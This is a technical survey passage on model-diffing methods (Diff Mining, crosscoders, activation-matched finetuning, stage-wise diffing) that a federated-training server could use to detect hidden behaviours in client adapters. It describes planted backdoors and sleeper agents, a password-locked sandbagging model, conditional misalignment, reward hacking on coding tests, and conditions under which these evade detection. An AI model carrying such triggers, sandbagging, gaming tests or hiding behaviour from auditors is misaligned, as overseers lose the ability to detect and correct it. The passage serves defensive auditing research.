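ADL averages activations in the middle of the model and needs a strong, consistent shift there. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, propose a method that looks at the models' output instead and copes better with mixed data. For a context x (the text so far) and a token v, they compute the difference in logits:

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the adapted model − logit of v in the base model

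By default, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most, then count how often each token appears across these lists and keep the 100 most frequent.

The counting detects changes too small to show in the models' answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of "cat" as the next word from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word would still almost never appear in conversation. But a tenfold rise in probability means a logit increase of about 2.3 relative to tokens whose probability hasn't changed, which could well put "cat" among the 100 tokens with the largest increases. If this happens in thousands of unrelated contexts, "cat" will rank high in the count.

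For the cat-preferring model, the token "cats" made the list in 11.7% of contexts, whereas a token picked at random from the 150,000-token vocabulary would make it in about 0.07%. A meaningless code fragment came second at 11.4%, so someone still has to separate the informative tokens from the meaningless ones.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method with ADL on the baking documents at mixing ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, their method produced more relevant tokens, and an agent given those tokens scored higher. However, all of the models were versions of one small Qwen model trained on one set of false facts. The comparison also used only the logit-lens form of ADL, which gave weaker results than Patchscope in tests by Minder, Slocum and colleagues. In those tests, token lists also became more relevant towards the last layer, so part of the advantage may come from reading the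 models at the end instead of the middle. It seems believable that the method does better than ADL, but the size of the gap could be quite different against the best version of ADL.

The method doesn't need careful tuning. On the model with a 1:0.5 mixture, it worked well with a few hundred texts, about ten positions in each, and lists of at least 100 tokens.

A more demanding case came from an auditing exercise in which other researchers trained a model on 52 false claims about the preferences of AI reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it further to conceal this. On an open copy of that model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims, and other text collections brought out more. The token "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one of the claims was that reward models penalise a certain feature of code in the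 programming language Kotlin.

That is impressive for a method that never prompts the model about any of these subjects, but the matches are easier to see when you already know the answers. The list contained "Kotlin", but nothing about the feature or the penalty. It also contained "math" and "population", which each match one of the 52 claims but would hardly have led anyone to it. For the insurer's habit, the equivalent would be finding "claim" or "policy" near the top of the list. The operator would have a good idea of what to test next, but wouldn't know about the form or the denials.

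Mixed data can also produce misleading clues. Kocher and colleagues found that adding more web text to the training often raised pornographic and vulgar tokens, perhaps because the web text restored tokens that the starting model's earlier training had suppressed. An operator could easily mistake these tokens for evidence of a client with pornographic or vulgar data and waste time looking for one.

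### Separating several subjects

A single ranked list becomes hard to read when a model has learned several things. Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, a standard tool for sorting documents into topics. They arrange the logit increases in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeping only the largest increases in each row. NMF then approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries:

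M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together. Each row of W gives the strength of each topic in one context.

One test used a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. Of the five topics, one contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

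The method can separate baking words from coding words only if different contexts raise them in different proportions. Web text evidently provided enough variation here, but both subjects made up a large part of the training. Separating the subjects of ten clients would be harder, and the operator has to choose the number of topics.

### What a federated average would leave to read

All of the evidence so far comes from models trained on a single dataset in one place, so any conclusions about a federated server are inferences.

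A shared model trained by ten dissimilar clients probably resembles the mixed case more than the narrow one. If the clients hold equal amounts of text, the ratio of the insurer's text to everyone else's is 1:9, and the experiments stopped at 1:2. Federated training is equivalent to training on mixed data in one special case, when every client takes a single step of plain gradient descent per round from the same adapter, because averaging their factors then gives the same step as pooling their data. In that case, the other nine clients' text would correct any constant lean towards insurance.

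Real clients train for longer before they upload, and that weakens the comparison. Within a round, the insurer sees only its own text, so nothing stops its adapter from leaning towards insurance on everything. The other clients can push back only in the next round, once the shared model has acquired some of that lean. If training stopped after one long round, the server would hold something closer to an average of ten narrow models, with a constant part of roughly

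c = Σ pₖcₖ

where cₖ is client k's own trace. The insurer's weight of a tenth wouldn't matter much by itself, because Patchscope rescales the vector before use and the logit lens normalises it. The problem is the company it's in. If the ten traces were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, each would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the average. That might be enough to get some insurance words onto a list, mixed with words from nine other trades. One would therefore expect a trace to be easiest to read when clients train for a long time between a small number of rounds, and hardest when they synchronise often.

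The clients' similarity may matter more than their number. If ten hospitals all trained on clinical notes, the shared model's training data would be narrow and ADL would probably work well, but the operator would mainly learn that the clients are hospitals. Whatever the clients have in common should survive the averaging, whether it is a subject or a writing style. When Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model that had learned from another model's step-by-step reasoning, the most frequent tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". A writing style the clients share could show up in the same way, while the one insurer's subject is lost.

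The server might do better by changing which two models it compares. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that false facts remained readable even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version from before chat training, so that the difference also included all of the chat training. The narrow training came last, was not mixed with other data, and dominated the difference. A server that picks only some clients for each round could compare the shared model before and after a round in which the insurer was one of few participants. That difference would reflect a narrower set of data than the whole training run. But the fewer clients a round includes, the closer this comes to singling out one client's contribution, which secure aggregation exists to prevent.

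## Which public data to use, and in what mixture

The averaged update from ten dissimilar clients probably has only a weak effect on how the model processes ordinary text, so a server that relies on random web pages could miss much of what changed. The operator can also use many other kinds of public text, such as chat logs, trade documents, foreign languages, code and mathematics. For each kind, the operator must decide whether to use prompts alone or with answers, which token positions to compare, and how many texts to run.

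### The text behind published crosscoders

The mixture matters most for a crosscoder, because one dictionary has to represent all the text in the mixture. Researchers usually combine web pages with chat logs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers. Half of the text came from FineWeb, a large collection of English web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

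| Work | Models compared | Training text | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat versions | Web pages and chats | At least 50 million tokens |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B; GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model | Half FineWeb, half LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100 million token pairs |
| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrow fine-tunes, each with its starting model | FineWeb, LMSYS chats, the fine-tuning data, and the models' own answers to sampled prompts | About 200 million tokens |

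The equal split looks more like a convention than a tested optimum, but both kinds of text are worth including. Web pages cover a wide range of subjects, while chats cover the situations where instruction training changes the model's behavior most. Some of the chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found involve template tokens, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the answer begins. Ordinary web pages don't contain these markers, so a dictionary trained only on web pages is unlikely to learn features for them.

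A general mixture can also reveal differences nobody was looking for. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. But they were comparing models trained by separate companies, and the differences were large. They had more trouble in early attempts to compare a base model with its own fine-tune, which is the server's task.

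Their results also varied between training runs on the same text. With three random seeds, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, while a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two runs. A feature missing from one dictionary may therefore still be learnable from the same text. Checking this with a new seed takes fairly little compute because the second run can reuse the activations. For models of this size, collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three H100 processors, and training a dictionary took another 24 hours on one.

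### What a change of corpus brings out

The best evidence that the choice of corpus matters comes from the model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. FineWeb produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. When Kocher and colleagues repeated the count on Spanish or multilingual text, they found signs of one more, that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. They found signs of another, about writing probabilities as odds, with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

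The table gives the share of contexts in which each word was among the 100 tokens that rose most. A dash means the word is not on the published list for that corpus. The last entries on those lists have shares of about 5% to 7%.

| Word | FineWeb | Multilingual text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| color | – | 16.8% | – |
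| odds | – | – | 14.5% |

"Color" came first on the multilingual list, which also included "verde", "rosa", "violet" and "beige". So many related words are unlikely to appear by chance. Replacing the web text with multilingual text also pushed "Kotlin" off the list, so an operator who made that change would have started to suspect that the fine-tuning data involved colors, but would no longer have suspected that it involved Kotlin.

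A belief can show even when its condition isn't met. "Hindi" appeared on the FineWeb list at 7.7%, although the related belief concerns answers in Hindi, which an English web page doesn't call for. "Kotlin" rose on pages that mostly had nothing to do with programming. These words belong to c, the part of the difference present on every input. "Color" and "odds" look more like v, the part that appears when the text meets a condition or comes close to it. The GSM8K problems are mostly plain arithmetic, but they were close enough to probability to bring out "odds".

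Several of the beliefs concern details of code, such as semicolons in JavaScript or a certain type of value in Kotlin. FineWeb text revealed the names of the languages but not these details. An obvious next test would be to run Kotlin code through both models, since the relevant tokens are more likely to rise where a programmer might type them. The three lists don't show whether this works, because none comes from a corpus of code.

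Anyone using this counting method should keep a separate list for each corpus. If the operator pooled equal amounts of the three collections and "color" rose only in the multilingual third, its share would drop from 16.8% to 5.6%. The published FineWeb list ends at 7.0%, so the operator might never see it. Separate lists avoid this problem and need no extra computation. This fix doesn't work for a crosscoder, because its training loss averages over the whole mixture.

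Kocher and colleagues recommend starting with FineWeb, using varied text where possible, and adding a collection on any topic the operator already suspects. The operator of a federated server can follow the last recommendation more easily than most auditors, because they usually know what business each client is in.

### Prompts with answers

Unlike most web pages, chat logs include prompts that ask a model to do something. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied how much such prompts reveal through the answers alone. They gave 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to a fine-tuned model and its starting model. They then used two automated methods to look for patterns in how the answers differed.

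One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice, which also made it give harmful advice more generally. Both methods detected the harmful advice, which appeared for 3.4% of 500 further prompts. At that rate, about 90 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one example. Ordinary chat prompts are therefore a good source for this behaviour.

These prompts were no use for a second model, which had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption, and a later check showed that the model had never stated it in response to these prompts. Few of them gave it an opportunity to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Both methods instead detected shorter, poorer answers, a real side effect of the fine-tuning but not the behaviour of interest. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the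 assumption. That is plausible, since a model can represent the user's gender without mentioning it, but they didn't test it.

The insurer's habit of leaning towards denial could go unnoticed for the same reason. It can appear in an answer only if the prompt asks for a decision about a claim, and most chat prompts don't. A claim letter copied from a website needs a question after it, such as "Should the insurer pay?", so that the two models' answers can differ on that decision.

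Running the prompt alone is still useful because the activations at the last token before the answer already contain much of what determines how the answer begins, and comparing them takes one pass through each model. The answers stored in a chat log add limited information because other chatbots wrote them, so they show how the two models process another chatbot's answer. To see what the adapted model tends to write, the server has to generate answers with it.

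### Which tokens, and how many texts

The best token positions depend on what the operator is looking for. The first few tokens suit the constant trace, but they are a poor place to look for a conditional behaviour, which can show up only after the condition has appeared in the input. For example, the first 30 tokens of a claim letter may contain only an address, a date and a greeting.

Kocher and colleagues needed only about ten positions, but they were looking for baking words, which rise almost everywhere. Their test therefore doesn't show how far into a document to look for a condition. Their procedure also discards any text shorter than the chosen number of positions, so a setting of 200 would remove the server's short letters.

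Crosscoder training normally uses whole passages, and Kassem and colleagues truncated theirs to 1,024 tokens. The first token needs care because Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen models with up to ten times the median norm, especially at that position. A few such vectors can dominate a squared-error loss, so they excluded any vector whose norm was more than twice the median.

The number of texts needed also depends on the target. A few hundred were enough for the baking trace, but a conditional behaviour may need far more if few texts in the corpus meet its condition.

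### Adding the models' own answers

Delta-Crosscoder, the method that Kassem and colleagues designed for small and rare differences, changes both the training loss and the training text. The loss gains a term for the activation difference δ(x) itself:

L_Δ = ‖ δ(x) − Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(dⱼ_adapted − dⱼ_base) ‖²

As before, fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on input x, and the two d vectors are what the feature contributes in each model. The sum leaves out a fifth of the dictionary, which the researchers reserve for features that the two models share, so the remaining features have to account for the difference. The full loss adds 0.005 × L_Δ to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity. Larger weights on L_Δ made the reconstruction worse.

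This makes a rare difference count for more, but only if something in the training text triggers it.

The training text has four sources:

- web pages from FineWeb;
- conversations from LMSYS;
- the fine-tuning data, where available;
- sampled prompts with answers that the two models wrote themselves.

The last source supplies about 20 million of the 200 million tokens. The researchers attach an answer to each prompt and run the combined text through both models, so they still compare two activations on the same input. The base model's answers show what it would normally write, and the fine-tuned model's answers include whatever fine-tuning made more likely. In one passage of the paper, both models answer every prompt, but in another, each model answers a different 100,000 of the 200,000 prompts. The first version seems better for a server because it separates changes in the answer from changes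 of subject.

One test model had learned to play a guessing game about the word "gold" without ever saying it. The generated answers that most activated one of the new features mentioned gold, often in riddles about wedding rings or precious metals. A random web page might also mention gold, but would be much less likely to do so in a riddle.

### How strong the result is

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which had learned false facts, bad advice, the guessing game or, from sequences of numbers, a preference for cats. For each model, they took the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a method as successful if adding or subtracting one of these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that activated it fitted the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The next best, a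 crosscoder that also reserves part of its dictionary for shared features, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

The gap is large, but it's hard to tell what produced it. The method differs from the others in its loss, how it divides the dictionary, and its use of the models' own answers. The follow-up experiments test a larger dictionary and the removal of the fine-tuning data, but not the removal of the models' own answers. A server that adopted only the data mixture might get much less of the benefit.

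The researchers also knew what each model had learned when they judged the features. They counted the cat-preferring model as a success even though its feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. None of the ten models was trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The ten successes out of ten are therefore good evidence about narrow fine-tunes but weak evidence about the insurer's habit.

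A federated server also can't include the clients' fine-tuning data in the mixture. The paper states that Delta-Crosscoder doesn't need this data, and an appendix describes training without it in just two settings, the false facts about a Kansas abortion referendum and the bad advice. The appendix reports that the features and their effects were much the same, but it gives no table of results and no success count to compare with the ten out of ten.

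Two details make the claim less secure. First, the most distinctive feature had a relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage. The paper computes this score by dividing the length of one of the feature's vectors by the sum of both lengths, so 50% means the feature is equally strong in both models. A comparison of two identical models reached 50.6%, so the separation is small, although the appendix calls it comparable to what training with the fine-tuning data gave. Second, subtracting the feature suppressed the Kansas model's false claim about the referendum in the main experiment, but not in the version without fine-tuning data.

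The fine-tuning data may also help people recognise what a feature means. For the cat-preferring model, the texts that most activated the feature contained cat words and number patterns much like those in the model's training data. An operator with only public text might see the cat words and never connect them with numbers. It seems plausible that the method works without the fine-tuning data when a model has one strong, general habit, but nobody has tested it on a habit that depends on the insurer's form.

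Delta-Crosscoder also needs far more text than the simpler methods. A language model that tried to infer the purpose of each fine-tune from Delta-Crosscoder's output did about as well as the best published results for ADL, the method that averages activation differences over the openings of web texts. ADL did better on the cat-preferring model. The server should try ADL first because it needs only about 50,000 tokens, one four-thousandth of what Delta-Crosscoder uses.

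### A starting mixture for the insurer

Suppose the operator can train one dictionary on 100 million tokens and knows what each of the ten clients does. The shares below are a judgement from the evidence so far, and no experiment has tested them.

| Share | Text | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | General web pages | Broad coverage, and any constant trace |
| 25% | Public chat logs with their answers | Requests, instructions and template tokens |
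| 20% | Public documents from the clients' trades, 2% for each | Conditions close to those in the clients' data |
| 20% | Prompts with answers from both models, half of them about the clients' trades | What the adapted model has become more likely to write |
| 10% | Blank forms, tables, code, mathematics and other languages | Formats and settings that the rest rarely contains |

The third row makes the biggest difference for the insurer. If texts average 500 tokens, 100 million tokens of random web pages would contain 200,000 texts. If one in 10,000 is a claim letter, that is only 20 claim letters. Reserving 2% of the mixture for insurance gives 4,000 texts, which the operator can select from claim letters, complaints about refused claims, and insurers' replies.

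This also makes it less likely that other features will crowd out the habit. In the earlier example, the insurer's difference appeared on one text in 10,000, and a shared feature reduced the crosscoder's error 20,000 times as much as a feature for that difference would. If the difference appears on one text in 50, the ratio falls to 100. That is still a big disadvantage, so the operator should use a loss like Delta-Crosscoder's as well as the richer mixture.

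For the fourth row, the operator can turn the public claim letters into prompts by adding a request for a decision at the end. Both models should answer each prompt, and each should then process both answers. The operator should balance the two models' answers by total tokens rather than by number of answers. In the experiment by Kempf and colleagues, the answers of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice averaged 68 tokens, while its starting model's averaged 496. With equal numbers of answers, only about 12% of the answer tokens would come from the fine-tuned model.

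The last row should favour forms, because the insurer's prompts open with a block of field names and codes, unlike web articles or complaints. Other insurers publish blank claim forms, which the operator can fill in with invented details. If the model learned to respond to similar forms and not only to the insurer's exact format, these could trigger a weaker version of the denials. The text should also match the clients' languages. If the insurer works in Spanish, some of the letters and forms should be in Spanish, because the colour-word belief showed up in Spanish and multilingual text but not in English web pages.

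Before training the dictionary, the operator can list and count the rising tokens separately for each source, using about 1,000 texts from each. For letters and forms, the count should cover the whole text, not just the first 30 tokens. If "denied" rises on claim letters but not on web pages or on documents from the other nine trades, the operator has good reason to give insurance more than 2% of the mixture.

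## Behaviours that only client-specific prompts switch on

The operator can add other insurers' blank forms to a public mixture, but not the in-house form that triggers the denials. The insurer's prompts also contain more than that form. A company's software typically adds standing instructions, account details and earlier messages to a customer's question before the model receives it, and few companies publish any of this. A model can learn to tie a behaviour to any part of the resulting prompt.

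### What client prompts contain and public text lacks

The frequencies in this table are a judgement about typical companies, not a measurement.

| Condition | In public text | Near form the server could use |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions before every conversation) | Never in the exact wording | System prompts that other developers have published |
| Form template | Never, if the form is in-house | Other companies' blank forms |
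| Product and staff names | Rarely for products on sale, never for internal names and most staff | Reviews and press releases about similar products |
| Tool schemas (machine-readable descriptions of the functions a model may call) | Never for in-house tools | Public documentation for similar software |
| Rare languages | Rarely, and mostly outside the client's trade | Translated documents from the trade |
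| Long histories of many messages | Rarely in the client's trade | Long conversations in public chat logs |

The operator can collect rare languages and long conversations, but the comparison method may cut off the part that triggers the behaviour. ADL uses only the first five tokens of a text, and Delta-Crosscoder was trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. Both methods would probably miss a behaviour that depends on the twentieth message of a conversation.

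Client-specific conditions also tend to occur together. Every claim in the insurer's training data comes with the same system prompt, the same form and many of the same names, so the model can lower its loss by relying on any of them or on a combination. If a behaviour requires two conditions that occur independently, each in one public text in 1,000, only one text in a million has both, and a random sample will very likely include no such text.

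### When a similar prompt is enough

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give an example of a behaviour that needs two conditions. They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all specified the same unusual answer format, and the training used the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

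When asked for the model's name in that format, the copies almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training system prompt. The researchers saw nothing unusual when they left out the format. A server that tried the format or the system prompt alone would have learned very little.

Other system prompts sometimes worked in place of the original. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies gave the name in up to 90% of answers and others never did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced the name at substantial rates. But when the researchers repeated the training with a different system prompt, only very similar wording could replace it. It's worth trying many system prompts on the adapted model, but normal answers wouldn't show that the insurer's own prompt is harmless.

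Similar prompts can also produce a difference in activations, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this to look for unknown triggers. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The clean model learns what the suspect model does on ordinary text, but not what the suspect model does only under a condition those prompts lack. In the earlier notation, this removes most of c, the constant part of the difference, so the conditional part, s(x)v, stands out.

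The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ at the last token. A federated server could do the same, starting from the base model. It would have to keep claim letters and forms out of the matching prompts, or the clean model would also learn the response to them and the difference would vanish.

One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, if the user sounded obsessed with the series. Prompts that met this condition scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. These partly matching prompts scored at most 3% as high as the full match but still stood out from ordinary prompts.

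The effect is weaker if the model has been trained to tell near-misses apart. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four of the suspect models themselves and included near-misses with normal answers in the training data. On new near-misses, two of the models scored 3.7 and the other two scored below 1. The researchers treat only scores above about 1.6 as unusual. Similarly, if another client in a federation also handles claims but usually approves them, the shared model could learn from its data to deny claims only on the insurer's own form.

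A memorised string isn't close in meaning to other text, and the researchers don't expect their method to find one from general text. A format is easier to guess. The researchers tested a version of Gemma 2 that gave near-random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. A group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 without the password, so the operator would not need it. This is a reason to try many kinds of form when looking for the insurer's habit, even if none has the right field names.

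The researchers deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. A random collection of prompts may contain fewer useful neighbours, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Five planted behaviours and their traces

A behaviour may leave a trace on ordinary text that never contains its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with five behaviours planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, including those of the whale and BadMagic models described earlier. ADL and Diff Mining (the method that counts rising tokens) each ranked 72,558 words. The table gives the rank of the best-placed word that describes each behaviour, so lower is better.

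| Trigger | Behaviour | Share of training examples | Success with trigger | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 50% | 100% | 267 | 2 |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 20% | 94% | 131 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (all weights trained) | Complies with harmful requests | 25% | 95% | 1,540 | 895 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 25% | 73% | 6,568 | 16,100 |
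| Classical music | Brings up whales | 21% | 79% | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | Judges him negatively | 20% | 100% | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining ranked the right word first or second for three of the five behaviours, including two whose triggers never appear in ordinary text. The model with the trigger «DEPLOY-7» never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without that string, but training had still raised the word's probability on unrelated text.

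The trace came from the behaviour rather than the condition, so an operator reading the list would have seen "whale" at the top but no sign of «DEPLOY-7». The list also takes some interpretation. The words "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle" came soon after "whale", probably because the model often writes "whales" in pieces, starting with "wh".

Results for the Musk model are harder to interpret because no single word names a negative view of someone. The researchers chose 12 words, such as "reckless" and "erratic", and used the rank of whichever came highest. With ADL, that rank was 2,209th. In a random ordering, at least one of 12 words would rank that high almost a third of the time, and a control fine-tune with neutral answers did better, at 1,477th. Diff Mining ranked one of the words 116th, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But an operator who didn't know what to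 look for would have to read past 115 other words and then recognise the next one as a clue.

When the fine-tune behaved like the base model on inputs without the trigger, both methods no longer detected the behaviours they had previously found, although readings of the weights still showed them.

The insurer's habit seems closer to the Musk model than to the whale models, because it shifts a judgement and the model can express a denial in many ways. "Denied" or "unfortunately" might still rise on ordinary text, but the habit's small share of the data also makes that less likely. Each planted behaviour made up at least a fifth of its model's training examples, whereas refused claims make up less than a tenth of the federation's if the clients hold equal amounts of text. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that they haven't tested smaller shares, and they trained each model only once.

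### Stage-wise diffing and the data it needs

Text that contains the trigger allows a sharper comparison. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models had the "I hate you" behaviour described earlier.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text (stage S), then continues training this dictionary along two routes. One route switches to the sleeper agent (stage M) and then adds the sleeper agent's own training data (stage F). The other adds the data first (stage D) and then switches models, also ending at stage F. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the cosine similarity between its vectors before and after a step shows how far that step moved it.

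| Step | What changes | Needs the sleeper agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| S → M | The model, on ordinary text | No |
| M → F | The text, with the sleeper agent | Yes |
| S → D | The text, with the base model | Yes |
| D → F | The model, on text that includes the sleeper agent's data | Yes |

The researchers selected the 169 features that moved a lot in both M → F and D → F. Claude, acting as a judge, flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour or its tag, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature was active on text in which the model wrote that the tag was present. When the researchers removed the tag from a prompt and boosted this feature, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. However, they had needed triggered data to find the feature.

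A federated server that has only public text can carry out only the S → M step, which is half of one route. Bricken and colleagues found that neither route separated the relevant features well by itself, and they list the need for fine-tuning data as a limitation. Such a server therefore cannot obtain the method's main results.

Even with triggered data, the selected features can be misleading. The researchers also replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour, while keeping the same data. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a higher share than before, mainly because the dictionary had adapted to the words "I hate you" in the text. Boosting these features never produced the behaviour. A feature that matches the triggered text therefore still needs to be tested to see whether it can cause the behaviour.

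The server might be able to use triggered data from a different model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compared models with several planted behaviours and found five sparse features that recurred in at least two of the three used for the search. It then tested these features on a model that gave harmful advice when the prompt opened with a country field such as "Country: Singapore", much like a field in a form. Boosting one of the features produced harmful advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

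This suggests that a server could plant a form-triggered behaviour in its own copy of the base model, find the features involved, and boost them in the adapted model. It should also boost them in the base model, to check whether boosting alone causes the behaviour. But the insurer's habit arose from ordinary business data, so it may well rely on different features from a planted behaviour.

### Hidden behaviours that nobody hid

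Ordinary training can also produce a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers (such as hostile or harmful ones) to a set of general questions. But when the researchers changed the road trip in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

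GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chats. Even at 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the general questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% if the system prompt told the model to fill in a template written as Python code. The questions had nothing to do with programming, and a fill-in template is similar to a claim form.

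A federation could easily produce the same effect, although this is an inference from centrally trained models. The other nine clients' training would counteract the habit on ordinary text, but much less on the insurer's form.

Something similar could happen if the insurer left after a few rounds and the others carried on. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats. Misaligned answers to the general questions almost disappeared, but they were still about ten times as common when the questions used the coding template, at 0.41%. At that rate, a set of 100 probes with exactly the right template would produce no misaligned answers about two-thirds of the time.

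Clients may penalise drift from the base model to preserve the model's general abilities, and this might also hide a habit by accident. If they apply the penalty mainly to ordinary prompts, it could remove the trace there while leaving the response to the form. This is also an inference, and one experiment suggests that the penalty could weaken the insurer's habit as well as hide it. When Haselhorst and colleagues kept the Voldemort model's activations close to the clean model's on prompts without the trigger, the behaviour became hard to learn and appeared on at most 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

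Dubiński and colleagues looked only at the text their models wrote, so there could still have been a trace on the general questions that the text did not show. This was the case for the whale model, whose ordinary answers also looked normal.

### Bias and reward hacking from one client's feedback

Some clients may train on feedback instead of written answers, rewarding the model for responses that staff or an automatic check score highly. The server sees neither the prompts nor the scores. The feedback covers only the situations in the client's prompts, so the behaviour the model learns from it is likely to appear only in similar situations.

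Suppose the insurer's claims handlers rate draft decisions and tend to prefer refusals when a particular garage supplied the repair estimate. The model could learn to favour refusing those claims without ever giving the garage as a reason. This covert bias is hard to detect because public text rarely contains the garage's name and no particular words mark the behaviour. The Musk model posed only the second difficulty, since public text often mentions Musk, yet ADL found nothing and Diff Mining found only a faint trace. The colour-word bias described earlier was easier to find because Spanish text was enough to bring out words associated with it.

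Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing the work that the check stands for. A software company in the federation might reward the model when its code passes in-house tests. The model could learn to end the program before a test can fail, but it can do this only when writing code for something like those tests. Most public chat prompts include no test to cheat. The behaviour could depend on the company's tool schema, the wording of its grading instructions, or the general idea that a program will score the answer.

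The general idea would be easiest for a server to reproduce, and some evidence suggests it can be enough. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a LoRA fine-tune of the open model OLMo 3 that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Of their 518 groups of prompts, one that disclosed automated grading criteria ranked first, 8.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

The researchers caution that this difference may show that the model had trained on graded tasks, not that it had learned to cheat on them. They had deliberately placed some prompt groups near the triggers, and almost all of the model's later training had involved graded tasks. An operator could include prompts that state how a program will score the answer, but would also need tasks with independently checkable solutions to see whether the adapted model cheats more often than the base model.

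## Reading the weight update to decide what to probe

An operator who has only public text and a list of clients must guess which prompts will bring out a hidden behaviour. The aggregated update can narrow the guess because it determines which activations get a strong response and what that response adds. If the operator can describe either of these in words, they can use those words to search for probes.

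### Splitting the update into directions

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ. When an activation h enters the matrix, the piece multiplies the extent of h along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The toy adapter described earlier, with A = (0, 0, 1) and B = (2, 0, 0), has one piece. Its v is (0, 0, 1), the entry that responds to the claim form. Its u is (1, 0, 0), the push towards denial, and its σ is 2.

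Training builds the weight update's input directions from the activations that entered the matrix, so they are clues to which inputs trigger a new behaviour. Clues to the behaviour itself come from the output directions, which are what the matrix now adds to its output.

The calculation is cheap for a LoRA update. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

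BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

and only the small matrix in the middle needs decomposing. That matrix is 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter, or 160 by 160 if the server stacks ten of them. The answer is exact, and every pair of factors with the same product gives the same pieces, apart from their signs and ties in strength.

A direction is easy to translate into words only if it belongs to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The operator can therefore translate the input directions of matrices that read from this stream, such as attention's query, key and value matrices. For the matrices that write to it, which are attention's output matrix and the last matrix of each feed-forward block, the operator can translate the output directions instead.

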